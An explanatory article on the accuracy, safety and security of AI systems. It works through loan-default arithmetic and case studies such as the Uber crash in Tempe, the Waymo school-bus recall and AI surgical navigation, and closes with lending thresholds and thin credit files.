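# Accuracy of AI systems: how errors cause harm, and how much of the problem security can solve

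## What do accuracy, safety and security mean for an AI system?

An AI system turns data into an output, such as a credit score, a diagnosis, a paragraph of text or a command to a car's brakes. Most AI systems learn from examples and then have to handle cases that don't exactly match any of them, so some of their outputs are wrong. Some errors are minor, such as a bad film recommendation, but others injure people or deny them a loan, a benefit or their liberty. Security specialists work on preventing the errors that attackers cause, and engineers work on preventing the rest.

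OWASP's *AI Security Overview* states this division clearly. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, and the overview is the opening chapter of its guide to AI, the OWASP AI Exchange. "AI is in essence always guessing and therefore can always be incorrect," OWASP writes, and it gives two examples of the harm that may follow: an autonomous vehicle that fails to stop for a red light, and a lender that wrongly declines a loan. In this account, security deals with attacks that make a model incorrect by manipulating its behaviour, while data and model engineering deals with how correct the model is when nobody attacks it. If that is right, even perfect security would not prevent some of the harm, and anyone deciding where to spend money on an AI system needs to know how much.

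The December 2025 version of OWASP's *AI Security Overview* used the word "accuracy" where OWASP now writes "correctness". It stated more bluntly than the current version that unwanted behaviour caused by an attack is "by definition, an accuracy problem". It stated just as bluntly that security has to reduce the risk from those attacks but does not have to solve "the entire problem of creating an accurate model", which includes such work as choosing representative training data.

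Rob van der Veer, chief AI officer at the consultancy Software Improvement Group, founded the Exchange in 2022. It now has more than 170 authors, and anyone may reuse the text without permission or credit. Its influence comes mostly through formal standards. According to OWASP, it contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, the international guidance on security threats to AI. It also contributes to ISO/IEC 27091, on AI and privacy. ISO/IEC (2026) published 27090 on 14 October, and the European draft went out for comment in May.

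Both documents divide responsibilities in the same way. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, from the European standards bodies, "does not replace non-cybersecurity requirements", and a separate draft, CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has a part on accuracy alone. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary by the consultancy IsecT, criticises the international standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidental causes such as design flaws and bugs. On OWASP's view this is not a fault, because others are responsible for those causes. The agreement between the Exchange and the standards should not count as independent support, because van der Veer works on both standards.

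### Accuracy in the broad and the narrow sense

In the broad sense, accuracy is how far a system's outputs are right for the job people use it for. OWASP likewise ties correctness to the model's "business function". The job determines which mistakes count and how many are tolerable. Software that sorts holiday photographs may mislabel one picture in twenty and still be good, while a pedestrian detector with the same error rate would be useless. Similarly, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* that a system that draws inferences about people must be accurate enough for its purpose. Not every inference has to be correct, but the organisation must allow for the wrong ones and for their effect on decisions.

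Accuracy in this sense also covers whom the errors affect. OWASP divides correctness into performance and impartiality. Bias is any systematic incorrectness, for example when a program's predictions of a financial index are consistently about 10 points off. It becomes a failure of impartiality when the systematic errors affect a protected group, such as people of one ethnicity or gender. Two models can make the same number of mistakes but differ in impartiality because one concentrates its mistakes on a minority.

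The narrow sense is a number. The accuracy rate is the share of outputs that are correct on a stated set of cases:

accuracy rate = correct outputs ÷ all outputs

Accuracy is defined for a stated set of cases, so a rate of 95% on last year's applicants in one city may not hold next year or in another city. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is used on. OWASP warns engineers that evaluation "does not prove correctness" because a test result depends on the chosen data, the version of the model and the conditions of use.

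### Ten thousand loan applicants

An example with invented figures shows how much the two senses can differ. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan. If all of them got one, 9,000 would repay and 1,000 would default. The lender follows a model's advice and refuses 700 of those who would default and 900 of those who would repay.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender approves | 8,100 | 300 | 8,400 |
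| Lender refuses | 900 | 700 | 1,600 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The correct decisions are the 8,100 approvals of people who repay and the 700 refusals of people who would default. That is 8,800 out of 10,000, an accuracy rate of 88%. A lender with no model who approved everybody would be right 9,000 times, or 90%. Of the 1,600 people the lender refuses on the model's advice, 900 (56%) would have repaid, so most of the refusals are wrong.

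The table contains two kinds of error, and they mainly harm different people. A wrongful refusal denies a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it. The applicant loses the loan and whatever depended on it, and the lender loses some profit. A missed default is a loan to somebody who does not pay it back, and the lender bears most of the loss. The accuracy rate counts both kinds of error equally, regardless of how much harm each error does or who suffers it.

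A lender might sensibly prefer the model, which is 88% accurate, to approving everybody, which is 90% accurate. The model prevents 700 defaults but turns away 900 good customers. This is more profitable than approving everybody if an average default costs more than 900/700, or about 1.3, times what an average good loan earns. Defaults easily cost that much when borrowers leave most of the loan unpaid. So the model can be right for the lender's job even though it is less accurate than using no model. However, the lender's calculation counts the 900 good customers it turns away only as lost profit.

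Models of this kind usually produce an estimate, such as a 23% chance of default, and the lender chooses the threshold at which an estimate leads to a refusal. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a more lenient threshold, the lender might refuse only 400 defaulters and 300 repayers, even though the model and its estimates stayed the same. The accuracy rate would rise to 91%, the highest so far, but 600 defaulters would receive loans instead of 300.

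The base rate, which is how common the thing being looked for is among all the cases examined, matters just as much. In this example, 10% of applicants would default. Suppose only 2% would, and the lender still refused 70% of defaulters and 10% of repayers. Out of 10,000 applicants, it would refuse 140 who would default and 980 who would repay. The share of refused people who would have repaid would rise from 56% to 87.5%, even though the model distinguished the two groups as well as before. When a system looks for something rare, most of its alarms can be false even if it makes few mistakes overall.

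All 1,200 mistakes in the table are ordinary errors, meaning wrong outputs that occur without an attack. An induced error is a wrong output caused by an attacker. If a fraud ring taught 100 of the 700 defaulters the lender had refused to alter their applications so that the model rated them as good risks, the lender would make 100 more mistakes and accuracy would fall to 87%. Stopping the ring would bring accuracy back to 88%.

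### Robustness and safety

Robustness is the ability to stay accurate when inputs or conditions change. OWASP distinguishes between generalisation robustness and adversarial robustness. The first concerns natural variation, such as fog in front of a car's camera or an applicant with an unusual career. The second concerns malicious variation, such as a sticker designed to make the camera misread a road sign. Only malicious variation is a security problem, and the two kinds of variation often need different countermeasures.

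Adversarial robustness is measured by accuracy under attack, or robust accuracy, which is the share of cases a model still gets right when an attacker may alter inputs within stated limits. The usefulness of the measure depends on those limits. Letting an attacker change one field of a loan application is a real test of the model. But if the attacker may replace the whole application with a good customer's, any model that ever approves anyone will approve it, so the result would not measure robustness.

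Safety means being unlikely to cause harm, whatever the cause. OWASP defines harm broadly, as damage to the interests of people, the organisation that runs the system, or society, and says safety depends on three things. The system must be correct enough where harm is at stake, there must be measures to reduce the consequences when it is wrong, and it must be secure, because a compromised system can behave dangerously. Since safety depends on more than accuracy, a mediocre model may be quite safe if a competent reviewer checks every output. A car that reads 99.9% of traffic lights correctly is very accurate, but at a few thousand lights a year it would misread a few, so it is not safe unless something else catches those errors.

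Other writers distinguish safety from security differently. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use "safety" only for avoiding unintended harm and "security" only for resisting intentional attacks. If a hacker takes over a car and it crashes, they say, a security failure has led to a safety failure. They note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 uses "safety" more broadly, to cover malicious use as well. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, base the distinction on what needs protecting. In their account, safety typically protects the outside world from the system, and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. They found that some researchers treat security as part of safety, while others treat safety as part of security.

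The disagreement is mostly about words, but Qi and colleagues describe how it could do damage. Academics might call for "AI safety" rules and assume, without saying so, that these include defences against attack. Policymakers from fields such as nuclear energy, where safety and security have long had separate treaties and institutions, might assume that the rules exclude them. The wide sense of safety has a clear advantage when the subject is harm, because a pedestrian's injuries are the same whether fog or a saboteur misled the car.

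### Security and its three aims

Security is protection against deliberate attempts to alter, disrupt or extract information from a system. Specialists traditionally split it into confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the standard definitions, which CEN/CENELEC adopt, confidentiality keeps information from people not authorised to see it, integrity is the "property of accuracy and completeness", and availability means that authorised users can reach and use a system when they need it. OWASP matches these aims with the attacker's goals of disclosing, deceiving and disrupting, respectively. In the lender example, a thief might copy the applicants' income records or the model itself (confidentiality), a fraudster might tamper with the training data so that certain applicants always pass (integrity), and a vandal might flood the service with requests until it stops responding (availability).

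Only some of this affects accuracy. A thief who copies the income records does serious harm but doesn't change any loan decision. OWASP therefore regroups the three aims into two goals, protecting confidentiality and protecting correctness. Attacks on a model's behaviour fall under correctness. OWASP also puts attacks on availability there "for simplicity", reasoning that a system which gives no answer has not given a correct one. This grouping is convenient, but it overlooks a practical difference. A lender can fall back on a human clerk when its model is offline, but won't know it needs to when the model makes errors that nobody notices.

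Security can protect a model's integrity without making its outputs accurate, even though integrity is defined in terms of accuracy. The definition comes from general information security, which typically protects records from unauthorized changes. The lender's model may be exactly the one its engineers built, from data that nobody tampered with, on a server that nobody broke into, and the lender still refuses 900 people who would have repaid. Similarly, Lin and colleagues describe a medical diagnostic system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of biases in the model.

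### Accident and attack

Lin and colleagues use an example from communications engineering to explain why the cause of an error matters even when the victim suffers the same harm. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, which may corrupt it. She therefore also sends a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a publicly known rule. Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives. If his result differs from Alice's number, he knows that something has gone wrong.

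Suppose the checksum is the sum of the message's digits, a simpler rule than real checksums use. Alice writes "pay 250" and attaches 7. Noise turns the 2 into a 9, so Bob adds 9, 5 and 0, gets 14 instead of 7, and rejects the message. Now suppose an adversary, Eve, can change messages before they reach Bob. She also changes 250 to 950, but she knows the rule, so she replaces the 7 with 14. Bob's sum matches the checksum he received, and he pays out 950. The checksum catches noise because random changes are unlikely to leave the message and checksum matching, but Eve can recompute the checksum to make them match.

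The remedy is a message authentication code (MAC), a check computed from both the message and a secret key. Alice replaces the checksum S = CRC(m), where m is the message and CRC is a common checksum rule, with S = MAC(m, k), where k is a key that only she and Bob know. Eve can still alter the message, but without k she cannot compute the value that would make the altered message pass the check. Accidents and attacks call for different tools, here error-detecting codes and cryptography, so a designer who has tested a system only against noise has learned very little about how well it resists attacks.

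Qi and colleagues make the same point about probabilities. Accidents can be estimated from past data, and a fault that occurs by chance once in a million uses may be tolerable. But an attacker who finds the input that triggers it can exploit it every time. The lender with 10,000 applications a year would see such a fault by accident about once a century, but a fraudster who discovered it could trigger it in every application they submitted. People working on safety therefore tend to reason about averages, while those working on security tend to reason about the worst case. Because the accuracy rate is an average, it is a reasonable guide to ordinary errors but a poor guide to errors that an attacker induces.

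It is not always clear whether an error is an accident or the result of an attack. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as users did in 2016 when they provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into making offensive remarks. Whether such outputs count as induced errors depends on how much intent an "attacker" must have, and an operator who sees only the logs may be unable to tell what a user intended.

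The checks in the message example can't detect a mistake Alice made before sending, and this limit matters more for AI than the blurred line does. If she meant to write 250 but typed 520, the checksum and the authentication code would still match, because both compare what Bob received with what Alice sent. The lender's 900 wrongful refusals are mistakes of this kind.

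## How does a wrong output cause physical harm?

A wrong output causes physical harm only when a machine or a person acts on it, for example when a controller accelerates a car or a surgeon moves an instrument. Someone must also be exposed to that action, with no barrier that stops it or limits its effects in time. Preventing the wrong output, the action or the exposure would therefore prevent the injury, and so would an effective barrier. Making the model more accurate helps only with the first of these.

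Safety engineers use the word "hazard" for a condition in which an accident can happen. The textbook chapter *Safety*, on software that uses machine learning, gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. On an empty street it may do so for hours and hurt nobody. How much harm to expect depends on four quantities:

expected harm = number of decisions × chance of an error × chance that an error injures someone × severity of the injury

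Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's robots pass a million pedestrians a year and fail to detect one in 1,000. If one in 200 of those 1,000 undetected pedestrians is hit, and each victim spends four days in hospital, the expected harm is five collisions and 20 hospital days a year. Halving the error rate would reduce the hospital days to 10. Slowing the robots down might achieve more with the same detector. If slower robots hit half as many of the people they fail to detect, and each victim spends one day in hospital instead of four, the total falls to 2.5 days.

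The formula works best for one kind of error at a time, because an average across all errors hides large differences between them. A robot that mistakes a bush for a litter bin endangers nobody, but one that mistakes a child for a bush could injure the child. Engineers rarely know the exact numbers, but according to *Safety*, rough categories such as "very unlikely" and "severe" are usually enough to decide which hazards to deal with first.

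### Why errors come in runs

An accuracy rate is especially uninformative about a system that makes many decisions a second, because it doesn't show whether errors happen in a row. Suppose a car's camera takes ten pictures a second, and its detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of them. A single miss matters little, because the next picture arrives a tenth of a second later. But ten misses in a row leave the pedestrian undetected for a full second, during which a car going 30 mph travels about 13 metres.

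The errors are not independent, because whatever hides a person in one frame, such as glare or a dark coat, usually hides them in the next. Ten errors in a row are therefore far more likely than they would be if the errors were independent. In that case, the chance would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰, and a camera pointed continuously at pedestrians would produce such a run about once in 300 billion years.

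Suppose instead that the detector fails in only 0.1% of frames for 99 pedestrians out of 100, but in 90% of frames for the hundredth, who is pushing a loaded trolley and doesn't look like anyone in the training data. The average miss rate is still 1%, but the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, for the person with the trolley, and about one in 290 across all pedestrians. Two detectors with the same accuracy rate can therefore differ greatly in how often they miss somebody for a whole second.

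Backup systems raise the same problem. Two detectors that each miss 1% of people would both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases if their failures were unrelated, but nearly once in 100 if the same conditions caused both to fail. *Safety* recommends duplicate components mainly to protect against random hardware faults, which rarely affect two components at once.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

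On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system reported no sensor faults on the trip. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

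| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
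| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

These errors were closely linked because the same unusual outline, a person walking beside a bicycle, caused all of them over more than five seconds. The car still had time to stop. It was 243 feet (74 metres) away 3.9 seconds before impact, travelling at about 45 mph, and could have stopped in roughly 42 metres within the system's own limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. It kept going because of how the rest of the system used the classifications.

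Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, which would have shown it moving steadily across the road, whatever its type. The software then predicted the object's path from its type alone. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. NTSB also found that the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

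The software didn't calculate that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact, and another design choice then delayed its response by one second, leaving only 0.2 seconds to act. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for that second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it didn't alert the operator that the second had begun. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres, which was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind.

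By then the permitted braking could not prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved her, but Uber's system switched that off whenever it was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. At 10 mph a car has less than 7% of the kinetic energy it has at 39 mph, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real chance of avoiding the crash was probably lower than 17 in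 20.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber made changes that did not require a model better at recognising pedestrians. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to brake fully even when it could not avoid a collision, and it made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's own system was driving.

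### Robotaxis in San Francisco and Austin

A safeguard can itself cause harm if a system uses it in the wrong situation. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, that dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle had thrown her into its path. This happened in San Francisco in October 2023, and the dragging probably added to her injuries. The car had stopped after hitting her, but its software classified the collision as a side impact, and the programmed response was to pull over out of traffic. Pulling over is normally a sensible precaution, but it was dangerous here because the design let the car move again without establishing where the person was. Cruise stopped driverless operations later that month.

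In autumn 2025, driverless cars run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on while children might still be crossing. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. A software release in August had changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the system sometimes calculated that a stopped Waymo was blocking the bus. An older rule, meant to keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, then overrode the decision to stay stopped.

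The prediction was wrong, and the ranking of the two rules turned that error into a dangerous action. The old rule had not produced this behaviour before the August release, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem. Unlike a single human driver who misjudges a school bus, a faulty software release can repeat the mistake in every car that runs it, and this fault was in all 3,067 cars that Waymo recalled.

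Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault but no collisions, and told the regulator that the cars' equipment for detecting and avoiding people had worked throughout. That equipment may well have prevented injuries, but 12 incidents are too few to show that it was adequate. If each incident had carried a one-in-ten chance of hitting someone, there would still have been a 28% chance of no collisions. In one incident in Austin, Texas, a Waymo started moving while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

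Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025. It believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district wanted Waymo to stop operating near schools while children were arriving and leaving, and NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. Stopping at those times would reduce exposure, the third link in the chain, without changing the software.

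In a later incident, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Correcting the rule about blocking buses could not have prevented this, because the car drove on after a wrong answer. Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody was hurt. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents took place after Waymo said the correction was complete.

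### Errors in the operating theatre

During surgery the patient is always exposed to harm, and the surgeon may be the only safeguard against a wrong output. Surgeons operating on the sinuses work close to the brain and major arteries, and some use navigation systems that show them where their instruments are. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, examines one such product, the TruDi Navigation System. In 2021 its manufacturer, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added a machine-learning algorithm to the device, which had been on sale for about three years.

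Problem reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, rose from eight before the change to at least 100 after it, according to Tom's Hardware. At least ten people had reportedly been injured by November 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026). The injuries included punctured skulls, leaks of the fluid around the brain, and strokes after damage to major arteries. Two stroke patients in Texas have sued, alleging that the AI in TruDi caused their injuries.

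If the allegations are true, the error caused harm in only three steps: the system displayed a wrong position, the surgeon relied on it, and the instrument damaged an artery. But nobody has established that this happened. The FDA collects such reports but doesn't determine their causes, and Reuters could not independently verify the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link.

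The rise from eight reports to 100 is a reason to investigate, but it can't show that the algorithm made surgery more dangerous. Reports would also rise if more hospitals bought the device or surgeons became more willing to report problems. Measuring a change in risk would require the number of operations, the first term in the expected-harm formula. In the Tempe case, the NTSB could separate the model's error from the design choices because it had a moment-by-moment log of what Uber's system did. The FDA's incomplete reports do not allow a similar reconstruction.

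Recalls are broader but less direct evidence of harm, because a device can have a fault that never hurts anyone. Reuters reports that researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the usual rate. Such early recalls suggest that faults often escaped notice before the devices went on sale.

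### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how consistently a system or component does what its specification requires. Like accuracy, it is only one part of safety. *Safety* gives an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson of a tank that holds flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often. But when a thick-walled tank bursts, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high can make even a thin-walled tank safer.

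A buyer who compares AI systems only on accuracy can choose the more dangerous one. Suppose one system errs once in 100 decisions, but its barriers let only one error in 100,000 injure anyone. Another errs once in 10,000 decisions, and half its errors injure someone. In a million decisions, the first makes 10,000 errors and causes an average of 0.1 injuries, while the second makes only 100 errors but causes 50 injuries.

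The chapter therefore treats a learned model as an unreliable component and recommends building protections around it. These include fixed limits outside the model, an independent system that detects mistakes, human oversight, and ways to undo an action. A collision is harder to undo than a refused loan, so protections against physical harm usually have to act before anyone can review the decision. Some protections work regardless of what caused the error. For example, emergency braking that doesn't depend on the main model can stop a car whether that model failed because of fog or because of stickers someone put on a road sign.

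Accuracy still matters because barriers fail too, and a more accurate system leaves fewer errors for them to stop. Barriers can also cause harm. A car that brakes for every uncertain object may cause crashes behind it, and a more accurate model lets engineers make the car brake sooner without as many false alarms.

### Do driverless cars injure fewer people?

A driverless car that makes mistakes can still reduce injuries if it replaces drivers whose mistakes do more harm. In a study that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published in July 2026, Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four US cities from 2021 to 2024. The two groups' crash reports were hard to compare because driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contacts, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less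 often than people* (2026).

To make the figures comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the description of each driverless-car crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They disregarded damage to expensive sensors, which an ordinary car doesn't have. Of 736 crashes involving several companies, 159 met or might have met this test. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars driving without a human behind the wheel. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that mode, while human drivers drove 222 billion in the same areas. The table gives crashes per million miles, excluding freeways.

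| | All crashes: Waymo | All crashes: humans | Difference | Injury crashes: Waymo | Injury crashes: humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | 0.25 | 1.33 | −81% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | 0.39 | 1.73 | −77% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | 0 | 1.42 | −100% |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

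The overall reduction of 68% is too large to be due to chance (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%), but the Austin figures rest on only two Waymo crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suspects that San Francisco's poor result reflects inconsistent reporting to the police. The injury figures support this, because people report crashes with injuries more consistently than minor ones, and San Francisco's results for those crashes are similar to those in Phoenix and Los Angeles.

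The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two further limits. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, and freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, so the comparison is fair for city streets but can't be extended to faster roads. Driverless cars also often travel empty, as they did in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. Part of the 81% reduction in injury crashes therefore comes from empty seats rather than better driving, although empty seats do prevent injuries.

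The study also could not show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one in 50 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

Waymo's own analysis now covers far more driving, with over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, regardless of fault, 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The 82% reduction in injury crashes corresponds to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that about 185 still occurred. Waymo is reporting on its own product, but the independent study found a similar reduction in injury crashes over the earlier period. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the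 cars operate only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

Critics also dispute using the average human driver as the standard. Streetsblog USA considers that standard far too low, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. It is the right comparison for predicting what happens if robotaxis replace a typical mix of drivers, but a careful driver is a better standard for judging whether a particular crash was avoidable.

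Even that standard is open to dispute. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The company said that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph, considerably faster than its car did (Education Week, 2026). But a careful driver might have avoided that situation by slowing down before the child appeared. NHTSA is therefore examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools at the start and end of the school day.

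The average crash rate can also fail to reflect a specific danger. The school-bus fault put children at risk but caused no known collisions, so it would not have raised Waymo's crash rate. Regulators learned of it from reports of individual incidents.

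## How does a wrong output lead to an unjust loan refusal?

A person harmed by a wrong output from a credit model usually can't tell that the output was wrong. Typically, a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments, supplies a file on the applicant. A model uses the file to estimate the probability that the applicant will default, often expressed as a credit score. If the estimated risk is above the lender's threshold, the lender refuses the loan and sends the applicant a notice, which may not explain why.

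Mistakes can occur at several of these steps. The file may list a debt that belongs to someone else, or the model may estimate the risk wrongly. The notice may give a reason that had little to do with the decision, so that the applicant tries to fix the wrong thing. But even when the file, the estimate and the notice are all correct, many refusals will be wrong because of where a sensible lender sets its threshold.

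### The lender's threshold

Suppose a lender makes a profit g on each loan that the borrower repays and a loss L on each default. If applicants of a certain kind default with probability p, the average profit from lending to them is

(1 − p) × g − p × L

Lending pays only if this is more than zero, which means that g must be greater than p × (g + L). The lender should therefore approve an applicant only if

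p < g ÷ (g + L)

L is usually much larger than g, because a defaulter may leave most of the loan unpaid while a good borrower brings in only the interest, less the lender's costs. With g = $1,000 and L = $9,000, the limit is 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or 10%.

Now suppose 100 applicants each have a 12% risk of default. If the lender approved them all, 88 would repay and earn it $88,000, but the 12 defaults would cost it $108,000. It would lose $20,000, so it refuses all 100, including the 88 who would repay.

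The model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that exactly 12% of the applicants it puts at 12% risk would default. The wrongful refusals occur because the lender cannot tell from the model's output which 12 of the 100 would default. A more informative model might divide the same 100 people into 80 with a 5% risk and 20 with a 40% risk. The lender would then approve the 80 and refuse the 20, of whom 12 would have repaid. Wrongful refusals would fall from 88 to 12, even though both models are perfectly calibrated. No model could prevent all wrongful refusals, because some defaults result from events after the decision, such as illness or the loss of a job.

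The threshold also depends on how much the lender earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default. If the loan were secured on property and a default cost only $4,000, the threshold would be 20%, and the lender would approve all 100 people on the same estimates. Without that security, the lender could charge them more. At a 12% risk, it would break even with a profit of about $1,230 per repaid loan, provided the higher price didn't cause more defaults.

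Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used a fuller version of this rule to study US mortgages, with separate terms for fees, interest and other costs. They also estimated the actual default risk of borrowers near the threshold. US regulators regularly examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks become more lenient shortly before an examination. The extra loans go to people whom the bank would otherwise have refused, so the default rate on those loans is the default rate at the threshold. If a bank makes ten extra loans and three borrowers default, that rate is 30%. For people refinancing a mortgage, the actual rate within two years was 6.9% for ethnic minorities and 6.3% for others. More than nine in ten of these borrowers did not default, so many people just beyond the threshold would probably have repaid too.

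### Why wrongful refusals stay hidden

A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay the loan, so the lender gets no evidence that a refusal was wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, the lender's records would show 1,600 refusals, but not that 900 of them were wrong. By contrast, each missed default produces a loss that the lender can investigate.

This also makes the model harder to correct. If a lender wrongly believes that self-employed people are bad risks and refuses them all, it never collects the repayment records that would prove it wrong. Retraining the model on the lender's own data won't help, because the data cover only people the lender approved.

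A lender could find out by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. In the example above, each loan to an applicant with a 12% risk loses $200 on average, so 1,000 test loans would cost about $200,000. Some of those borrowers would also default and damage their credit records.

Credit analysts call estimating these missing outcomes "reject inference". Blattner and Nelson did this by tracking the other debts of 27.4 million refused and 20.3 million approved mortgage applicants for two years after they applied. Among those with credit accounts, 36% of the refused applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a debt, compared with 9.5% of the approved ones. Lenders were right that the people they refused were riskier on average, but nearly two-thirds of the refused applicants with credit accounts did not fall seriously behind on any debt.

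It doesn't follow that two-thirds of the refusals were wrong, because a person who keeps up with a credit card might still struggle with a mortgage. Other debts are only a rough guide. Among approved borrowers who fell 90 days behind on another debt, 42% also fell behind on their mortgage. Blattner and Nelson also had to infer refusals, counting an application as refused if no new mortgage followed within nine months, so their figures include some people who changed their minds.

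### Thin files

Some applicants are harder to assess than others. Blattner and Nelson used records of 50 million people from the credit bureau TransUnion to test how well a common credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted serious arrears on debts other than mortgages. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who will keep up with payments above a randomly chosen person who won't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

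| Mortgage applicants | AUC of the credit score |
|---|---|
| Not from an ethnic minority | 0.863 |
| From an ethnic minority | 0.805 |
| Higher income | 0.868 |
| Lowest-income quarter | 0.787 |
| 10 to 14 accounts on file | 0.85 |
| One or two accounts on file | 0.72 |

A file with few accounts or a short history is called "thin". Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Differences in the files' contents, including thinness and past defaults, explained about half of the gaps between groups.

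Better algorithms did not close the gaps in accuracy. Blattner and Nelson built their own models from 219 items in the credit files. Their best model had an AUC 0.047 higher for non-minority applicants than for minority ones. Training a separate model for each group left a gap of 0.048, and weighting both groups equally in the training data left a gap of 0.046. The files of disadvantaged applicants contained less information about who would default.

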